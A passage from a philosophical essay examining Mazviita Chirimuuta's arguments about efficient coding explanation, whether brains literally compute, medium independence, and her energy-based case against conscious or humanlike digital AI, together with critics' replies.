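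In *Pluralistic Mechanism*, Wajnerman Paz (2017) accepts that efficient coding models bring some pluralism but argues that every explanation in cognitive neuroscience is at least partly mechanistic. The reason, as Fuentes (2023) sets out in *Efficient Mechanisms*, is that nobody can judge whether a circuit's strategy is efficient without knowing what the strategy is, so explaining why a circuit works as it does presupposes explaining how it works. Wajnerman Paz also considers the normalisation equation a full mechanistic model, because it describes a suppressive effect and omits only what makes no difference to the result. This seems right about normalisation, but the same claim is harder to make about the Gabor model.

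Fuentes wants to combine computational and mechanistic explanation. He defines an efficient mechanism as one that performs its task by a strategy that optimises things like energy use, speed and accuracy. Asking why the brain uses a strategy then helps to establish what the mechanism is for. Fuentes presents this as a correction to Chirimuuta, but he overstates her view when he reads her as thinking the two kinds of explanation are unrelated. She wrote that computational explanation is not entirely insulated from mechanism and that the two may well be complementary. Barberis (2017), in *Mechanism, Explanatory Pluralism and Efficient Coding Explanation in Neuroscience*, similarly counts her among the critics who accept that mechanistic research is important, even central. Much of the remaining dispute is over whether an explanation with both parts should be called mechanistic. Her objection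 to Kaplan's standard still holds, because a more detailed account of how a circuit works does not by itself explain why it works that way.

In 2014 Chirimuuta thought these explanations were still causal in a broad sense, since changing what an animal sees can change how its neurons code it. *Varieties of Difference-Makers* describes her later view that the mathematical principles behind efficient coding make a difference without being causes. Nobody can alter a mathematical principle, but a model might show how neurons would behave if, impossibly, the principle were different. The article questions whether this later view captures everything that makes a difference in such models. Her earlier view is easier to defend, because experimenters can change an animal's surroundings and see what happens.

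### Is the brain literally a computer?

The 2014 paper is ambiguous about whether brains compute. Chirimuuta describes canonical neural computations as operations that neurons and circuits perform, but she also writes that calling the brain a computational system is just a way of modelling it. *The Brain Abstracted* takes the second view. On the literal interpretation, a computational model describes computations that the brain carries out. On the analogical interpretation, which she prefers, the model implies only that the brain resembles a computer in some respects, and this lets researchers set aside much of the biology.

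The philosopher Mark Sprevak, in *Reinterpreting Neurocomputational Models*, agrees that these models simplify but denies that this makes them analogies. His first counterexample is a pocket calculator. We say it computes addition, but addition applies to every pair of numbers, and the calculator can handle only those that fit on its display. It also works only under suitable physical conditions, which would not hold on the surface of the Sun. So "it computes addition" is an idealisation, even though a calculator computes as literally as anything does.

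Sprevak's other counterexample is the optimising compiler, a program that translates a programmer's code into instructions for a particular machine. It may reorder the steps, replace a calculation with a table of answers, or add operations that might prove useful. People often can't understand the result, but we still mean it literally when we say that the computer runs the programmer's algorithm.

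Chirimuuta conceded that simplification alone does not show that a system isn't computing. But people build calculators so that their causes and effects match a formal description closely enough to be useful, and she asked why we should think evolution has worked like a computer engineer. Sprevak answered that organisms have to solve computational problems to survive and reproduce, and that natural selection could tune a brain to solve them much as engineers tune a machine.

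The philosopher Mohan Matthen added in the same discussion that evolution need not work like an engineer to produce a computer. Without a designer there is no intended way of matching brain states to numbers or symbols, but there may still be a correct one. This seems right. We know that calculators add because people built them to add, but that doesn't show that only built things can compute. Sprevak's answer has a gap too, because a problem we can state mathematically may have a solution that involves no computing. A tree has to get enough light, and we can describe that as an optimisation problem, but few people would conclude that trees compute.

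Chirimuuta then gave a more specific reason for her doubt. Engineers design digital computers so that software can be treated separately from hardware, whereas in living things function and material structure are usually closely connected. She pointed out that nobody expects a weather simulation to reproduce the weather, and she finds it implausible that the brain is the only natural object that a model of a few functional relationships could reproduce. But a simulated calculator really does add, so her comparison will not persuade anyone who already thinks that the brain computes and is therefore more like a calculator than like the weather.

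Michael Kirchhoff, whose *The Idealized Mind* came out in 2025, also rejects the literal interpretation. His *Author's Reply to Corey Maley* discusses the Laplacian of a Gaussian, a formula used in models of how the visual system finds edges. The formula assumes a curve that extends forever and numbers of infinite precision. No physical system can meet those conditions, though a computer can approximate the formula as closely as we like. Kirchhoff concludes that we can use such models without any evidence that nervous systems compute. The reply agrees with Chirimuuta but does not cite her, so it cannot establish that the book draws on her work. Sprevak's calculator example also poses a problem for Kirchhoff's argument. He accepts that ordinary computers compute despite falling short of the mathematics, so falling short cannot rule out that the brain computes too.

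Chirimuuta limits her argument to digital computers. Burnston objects that the book does not consider analogue computation, in which continuous physical quantities stand for the quantities in a problem. Neuroscientists now talk about computation in a broader sense, he notes, and philosophers have developed accounts of analogue computation that cover this sense. In the exchange with Sprevak, Chirimuuta allowed that brains might be much more like analogue computers, where structure and function are more closely tied. This makes her position more plausible but less radical, because many people who think the brain literally computes, including the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini, do not think it is a digital computer.

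### Medium independence

The separation of software from hardware is an example of medium independence, which means that the same process can be carried out in different physical materials. The philosopher John Haugeland introduced the term to the philosophy of computing in 1985. He pointed out that you could play chess with 32 radio-controlled helicopters on 64 rooftops. Billiards is different, because the size, shape and texture of the balls and table matter to the game. A silicon machine might be able to think if thinking is like chess, but the material could matter a great deal if thinking is more like billiards.

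Neal Anderson and Piccinini hold that all computation is medium independent. They see a computation as a general method for solving a mathematical problem that works in any material able to encode the problem and carry out the steps. The material still affects speed and energy use, but they treat these as facts about a particular implementation. Drayson took a similar position in a 2025 paper. In *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*, Chirimuuta describes Drayson as accepting that the physical properties of neural tissue affect how it processes information, but holding that computing means implementing a formal system, which is not tied to any physical properties.

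This threatens an argument Chirimuuta made in 2022. Piccinini thinks spikes matter for their rate and timing, which other materials could reproduce. She objected that spikes are closely tied to chemical signals, which depend on features such as the shapes of particular proteins. If Drayson is right, her objection shows only that the brain's way of implementing a computation depends on chemistry.

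Chirimuuta replied that she had understood the definition and rejected it. She sides with the philosopher Corey Maley, who argues that analogue computation depends on its medium. Maley's example is the differential analyser, a machine that solves equations with moving parts. How far a part turns represents a quantity, so a description of the computation must include the turning. Anderson and Piccinini answer that different materials can still carry out the same analogue operation. Chirimuuta grants that a rigid plastic disc could replace the metal disc in an analogue device without changing what the device does. Maley's case shows that some physical properties are essential to analogue computing, but many materials may share those properties.

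Her other reply uses the distinction in Danielle Williams's *Two senses of medium independence*. In Haugeland's sense of the term, we start with a formal description, such as a Turing machine (a mathematical definition of a simple computer), which we can specify without mentioning any material. In the sense Piccinini has used, we start with a physical mechanism and leave out details about what it is made of. Williams notes that someone can reject one sense and accept the other. For example, Maley's argument challenges the second sense for analogue machines but leaves room for formal descriptions of digital ones.

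Chirimuuta argues that people who say the brain implements formal systems confuse these two kinds of abstraction. Neuroscientists make models by leaving out most of what they know about neurons. Such a model does not show that the brain implements a formal system in the way a digital computer was built to. So even if all computation is medium independent by definition, we still need evidence that the brain computes. This is her better reply because it works whichever definition of computation we choose.

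Anderson and Piccinini think the gap can be crossed. They argue that a system performs a computation if, when we leave out its material details, what remains matches the mathematical definition of that computation under strict conditions, whatever the system's origin. This is a reasonable test, and it makes part of the dispute a question about evidence. A match with spike rates would establish that something in the brain computes, but not how much of cognition the match covers. In the 2026 paper, Chirimuuta says she intends to stay neutral on whether the brain's information processing counts as computation, a more cautious position than the book's. She asks instead whether another material could feasibly do what a brain does, which bears more directly on AI.

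In the 2026 symposium, Williams defends computationalism, the claim that part of cognition is computation, in a form meant to avoid two of Chirimuuta's objections. As Haueis explains, one objection is that the literal interpretation needs a non-trivial account of how brains implement computational descriptions. If any loose matching of states counts as implementation, even a brick wall implements a program. The other objection concerns whether the same computation can occur in both brains and machines. Williams replies that, on some accounts, cognitive systems compute without literally implementing the descriptions in scientists' models. She adds that someone could accept that different materials can realise the same computation and still deny that AI realises cognition in a strong sense. This version of computationalism seems to escape the objections, but it is a weaker claim because it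 no longer lets anyone infer from a successful model that a machine running it would think.

### Do the earlier and later views fit together?

In 2014 Chirimuuta argued that more biological detail can make an explanation worse. She now argues that the chemistry of living cells matters too much for a sparse model to capture everything a brain does. These claims are compatible, because explaining why neurons suppress one another is a much smaller task than reproducing all of a brain's abilities. The different mechanisms for normalisation that the 2014 paper discusses are all biological, and she agreed with critics of the stronger idea that minds could be realised in completely non-biological systems. The paper also appealed to efficiency, which she later used as a reason for thinking that brains depend on what they are made of.

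The 2014 explanations are harder to reconcile with the analogical interpretation. The paper followed neuroscientists in assuming that neurons compute, and that you have to say what a neural system computes to say what it is for. If computing is only an analogy, the explanation must rest on something else. Chirimuuta could restate it without mentioning computation, by saying that a neuron's response falls when its neighbours are active and that this makes the neurons' signals less redundant. Experimenters can check both claims.

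Even so, the restated explanation depends on normalisation, a mathematical pattern that appears in flies and mammals and in several senses, through different mechanisms. Formal idealism gives us reason not to assume that such patterns exist apart from the modelling. This caution is reasonable for a model that fits one kind of cell in one kind of experiment, but less convincing for normalisation. If the pattern came mainly from the modellers, its usefulness to the animals could not explain why it is there.

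## Whether AI could have a mind like ours

Chirimuuta argues that a digital computer could never do everything a brain does, whether or not the brain computes. Her book defends biological naturalism, the view that consciousness belongs only to living things. She uses "consciousness" to mean experience, such as what it is like to see a friend's face. The opposing view, computational functionalism, holds that carrying out the right computations is enough for consciousness, whatever the machine is made of. Chirimuuta accepts that a conscious silicon machine is conceivable, but she claims that the laws of nature rule out a digital computer with the general intelligence and sentience of an animal.

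### From missing biology to impossibility

Some artificial neural networks can match people at quickly naming the objects in photographs, and some researchers treat these networks as explanations of how the visual system does it. But people also have a visual experience of the object, which the networks don't explain. In *The Details Might Just Matter*, Chirimuuta calls this an explanatory gap built into the computational approach. Researchers who take this approach explain an ability by pointing to what brains and computers have in common, and consciousness is not one of those things. She suggests looking for an explanation of consciousness among the features that only animals have.

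Figdor objected that a model has no explanatory gap if it was never meant to explain experience. Chirimuuta answered that some enthusiasts do expect models to explain experience. They think that bigger networks will become conscious, and that researchers could then take them apart to find out why. Some people do hope for this, but a gap in an explanation doesn't show that a machine has no experience. Chirimuuta acknowledges this in the book, which therefore needs other arguments against conscious machines.

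Chirimuuta compares AI with steam engines. Engineers built the locomotive only to pull, which is just one of the things a horse does. It would have been unreasonable for a Victorian who saw a locomotive outpull the strongest horse to expect later models to jump fences. Chirimuuta thinks it is equally unreasonable to expect a program that plays Go, or one that produces sentences, to grow into a humanlike mind. The comparison suits the Go program better than it suits language models, which people now use for a wide range of tasks without anyone having designed them for each one.

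Chirimuuta also argues in the book that machines lack understanding, which she treats as the activity of making sense of a world one acts in. Networks trained on standard sets of photographs tend to classify objects by texture, while people go by shape. We would still recognise a shaved cat as a cat, because our idea of a cat goes beyond how cats usually look. Chirimuuta attributes this to our being living creatures who handle things and have purposes of our own. But in 2019 Geirhos and colleagues trained a network to go by shape, using images whose texture did not indicate what they showed. She calls this something of a kludge, because people go by shape even though texture is a good guide to ordinary objects. Still, the result shows that at least some of the difference came from the training and not from the lack of a living body.

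Her most direct opponents are the philosophers David Chalmers and Susan Schneider. Chalmers asks us to imagine replacing someone's neurons one at a time with silicon parts that respond to every input exactly as the neurons did, and Schneider has restated his argument. It seems implausible that the person's experience would fade or suddenly switch off along the way, so the finished silicon brain should be conscious too. Chirimuuta denies that such parts are possible. She thinks they seem possible only to people who have mistaken a simple model of a neuron for the real thing, which is another case of misplaced concreteness. In her view, anything that reproduced a neuron's behaviour precisely enough would have to be more like another living cell than an electronic component.

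Figdor doesn't see why the brain's complexity should make conscious AI impossible. Modellers might add parameters for the glia, for instance, and might capture what is essential to consciousness without duplicating every neuron. Figdor also objects that Chirimuuta takes whatever today's networks lack and assumes that consciousness needs it. Hodgkin and Huxley's model of the spike leaves out a great deal and still captures something, so Figdor asks which of the omitted biological features matter for consciousness, and why.

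Chirimuuta replied that in living things structure and function depend on each other. A protein, for example, cannot do its job without the shape it folds into. She thinks the same is true of the brain, and that a digital computer can reproduce very few of its structural properties. She also limited the impossibility claim to standard digital computers. She left open how far non-living hardware might get if engineers modelled it more closely on the brain, though her bet was "not all the way". This was a concession, because the book had said that inorganic machines of any kind will not become conscious.

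The reply gives a reason why a brain would be hard to copy, but it doesn't identify which features matter. An artificial heart can pump blood without muscle because pumping depends on only a few of the heart's properties. Chirimuuta allows for such cases when she says that engineers can replicate a function without the structure "in a very gross way". To rule out conscious computers, she would have to show that consciousness is more like a protein's function than like pumping. She admits that her training in vision science did not prepare her to say where to start looking.

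### The energy argument

In 2026 Chirimuuta turned from what is possible in principle to what people could feasibly build. She credits the philosopher Paul Thagard with anticipating her argument. In 2022 Thagard pointed out that even if thinking is a computation that any material could carry out in theory, other materials might need too much energy to do it.

Chirimuuta calls a system practically medium independent if a formal description of it accounts for everything researchers have found it can do, and if people could feasibly carry out that description in a fundamentally different material, such as silicon instead of living cells. "Feasibly" means within the resources humans can reasonably expect to have. If no description meets both conditions, the system is practically medium dependent.

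Today's digital computers are medium independent in practice, because engineers could build machines from other components to do the same jobs, if less efficiently. But they could not make one of Charles Babbage's mechanical computers big and fast enough to run Microsoft Word. Artificial neural networks run on silicon but reproduce only some of what brain areas do. A description that included the brain's chemistry might account for all of it, but Chirimuuta thinks running it would take far too much computation.

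Her argument that the brain is practically medium dependent starts from the fact that signalling takes energy, because sending a signal pushes a physical system away from the state it would settle into. Neurons also take a lot of energy to build and maintain. A large nervous system helps an animal survive, but the animal has to find enough food to run it.

Signalling takes the least energy when it uses what a material already does. Chirimuuta illustrates this with an arm. If someone signals only by raising or lowering it, the arm can send one of two messages, which is 1 bit of information. If the watcher can tell sixteen angles apart, the arm can send one of sixteen messages, which is 4 bits (2⁴ = 16), but the watcher is more likely to misread it. She argues that brains save energy in a similar way. Most of their signalling consists of low-energy local chemical reactions, some of which use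 pathways that cells already had for other purposes. Brains use spikes, which take more energy, for messages that have to travel a long way or arrive at a precise time.

A code that transfers easily between materials has to leave most of what each material can do unused. Morse code works with a lamp, a whistle or marks on paper because only the difference between long and short matters, so the lamp's colour carries no information. A digital computer represents information with two ranges of voltage and makes no use of its other physical properties. Some of its energy goes into keeping those properties from interfering, for instance by running fans. Chirimuuta concludes that such a wasteful brain could not have evolved, and that the brain's abilities therefore depend on many specific properties of living cells. Her argument assumes only that brains are much more efficient than a transferable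 design would be, not that they are perfectly efficient.

Chirimuuta cites an estimate that the brain runs on about 17 watts, while a large computing cluster uses about 2 megawatts, more than 100,000 times as much. Because a brain and a cluster do different work, we can't infer from these figures how much energy a computer would need to do what one brain does.

The arm example also shows a gap in the argument. Using sixteen angles gets more out of the arm than using two positions, but the same code would work with the hand of a clock. Chirimuuta accepts that analogue machines can be practically medium independent, so using a material efficiently does not tie a function to that material. Her conclusion follows only if the brain uses so many properties at once that no very different material has a similar set. This is plausible, given how much of the brain's signalling is chemical, but it needs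 evidence from neuroscience. She describes the question as open and notes, for example, that in a 2018 study by Arkhipov and colleagues, an extremely simplified model of the cortex performed surprisingly well compared with a more detailed one.

### How much efficiency can show

Anderson and Piccinini answered an earlier version of the argument in 2024. They count energy use as a feature of a particular implementation, so they said that other materials could run the brain's computations using a different amount of energy. They also denied that a computer wastes the properties that don't carry information, since many of these support the ones that do. They pointed to neuromorphic hardware, which imitates some features of neurons. Prototypes already perform tasks such as image recognition much more efficiently than digital processors.

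Chirimuuta's focus on feasibility is a good answer to the point about implementation. If copying a brain's abilities would take a data centre the size of Asia, as she puts it, it hardly matters that silicon could do it in theory. The prototypes are harder for her to answer, because if engineers can reproduce some of the brain's efficiencies in another material, the resources needed could fall a long way. Chirimuuta replies that neuromorphic engineers, like the designers of ordinary networks, mostly copy the brain's electrical signals and ignore its chemistry. She expects that a machine with a humanlike mind would have to contain living tissue, which engineers cannot yet build to specification.

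Anderson and Piccinini think that consciousness has aspects that are not computational, and that a computer simulation of a brain would leave these out. So they can reject Chirimuuta's argument about efficiency and still agree with much of her conclusion about AI.

Scientists can already simulate some of the brain's molecular processes on digital computers, but Chirimuuta says the simulations are so demanding that scaling them up to a whole circuit is not feasible. She acknowledges that researchers have not yet estimated how much computing this would take. That estimate is the most important number in the argument. Without it, we cannot tell whether the obstacle is today's energy supply, which might keep such a simulation out of reach for a few decades, or something closer to a physical limit, which might rule it out forever.

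*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) sorts objections to conscious AI into three kinds. Some dispute computational functionalism without ruling out consciousness in a digital machine, some hold that such consciousness would be very hard to achieve in practice, and some hold that it is impossible. The energy argument is a practical objection, whereas the book claims impossibility. Campero and colleagues also point out that someone's verdict on computational functionalism need not settle their verdict on conscious digital machines. A computational functionalist could accept the energy argument in full, holding that the right computations are enough for consciousness but that running them on a digital computer would take too much energy to be feasible.

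The energy argument concerns humanlike general intelligence, which Chirimuuta defines as the whole set of human capacities, including consciousness and understanding, achieved by approximating the brain's supposed algorithms on a digital machine. It does not limit how capable AI can become, and she allows that artificial networks may already have an "alien" form of intelligence. Current AI systems can often complete programming tasks that would take a skilled person many hours. This doesn't refute her, because a machine can do a programmer's work without working the way a brain does, and without being conscious. Performance still matters to her argument, because if digital systems matched everything we can observe people doing, using reasonable resources, it would be hard to maintain that those abilities depend on living cells. Her claim would then rest on consciousness and understanding,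 which are much harder to test for.

### Too messy or too neat?

In the 2026 symposium, the philosophers Zed Adams and Jake Browning ask which argument Chirimuuta is really making. Haueis reports that they find two in her work. According to the "too messy" argument, minds require biological complexity. Chemical processes inside and around neurons affect attention and the guidance of action, and they are too intertwined for a digital system to emulate. According to the "too neat" argument, living brains use energy far more efficiently than our best computers do. Adams and Browning ask whether the two arguments are compatible.

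The messiness and efficiency of brains seem to be connected. According to the 2026 paper, both arise because evolution put so many properties of cells to work. But combining the arguments about mess and efficiency weakens the one about mess. If scientists can already simulate some of the relevant chemistry, the obstacle to simulating the rest is expense, which a cheaper source of energy or a better kind of computer would reduce. Chirimuuta considers speculation about such breakthroughs unhelpful. That is reasonable when forecasting the next few decades of AI, but less so when defending the book's claim about what the laws of nature allow.

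Burnston's complaint that Chirimuuta oversteps her own limits also applies to the book's flat claim that computers could not be conscious. A framework centred on living tissue also simplifies, so she has no grounds for calling it truer than the computational one. Burnston thinks she should say only that it would be a mistake to identify consciousness with computation. She comes close to this in *The Details Might Just Matter*, where she writes that consciousness "may be medium dependent". This more cautious claim fits the rest of her philosophy better. It blocks the inference from a successful brain model to a conscious machine, but it does not amount to biological naturalism.

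### Other sceptics about conscious AI

There is little direct evidence that other sceptics about AI consciousness have built on Chirimuuta's work. The clearest citations are the ones she makes to theirs, such as her reference in the 2026 paper to a related argument by the researchers Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru. *Biological computation and the nature of software* (2025), a blog post, explains that on the biological computation view the brain does compute, but very differently from a laptop. It mixes discrete and continuous processes, it has no clean division between software and hardware, and its need for energy shapes how it processes information. Chirimuuta could accept nearly all of this, though she doesn't commit herself to calling it computation.

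Chirimuuta also cites the neuroscientist Anil Seth and the philosopher Ned Block, who have both recently discussed biological naturalism. In her 2026 keynote, *Evidencing Biological Naturalism*, she takes up Block's distinction between roles and realisers. A role is what something does within a system, and a realiser is the physical thing that does it. For instance, a key's role is to open a lock, and its realiser might be a piece of brass or steel. According to Chirimuuta, Block thinks the debate is about whether the computational role or the material realiser determines consciousness. She argues that in conscious living things the two are so closely bound that no one could separate the role from its material and reproduce it in another.

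This improves on the simpler version of biological naturalism, because she no longer has to explain how two systems that do exactly the same things could differ in consciousness because of what they are made of. However, it also brings her closer to functionalism. A functionalist could agree that roles in the brain are much more intricate than computational models suggest and still say that consciousness depends on those roles.

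In the keynote, Chirimuuta says that although the neuroscience is not settled, we can already rule out the medium independence of brain processes because medium-dependent processing is more efficient. The argument from efficiency cannot establish this. It gives a reason to expect that brains depend on their material in practice, but computational functionalists only need it to be possible in principle for another material to carry out the right computations, however much energy that would take.
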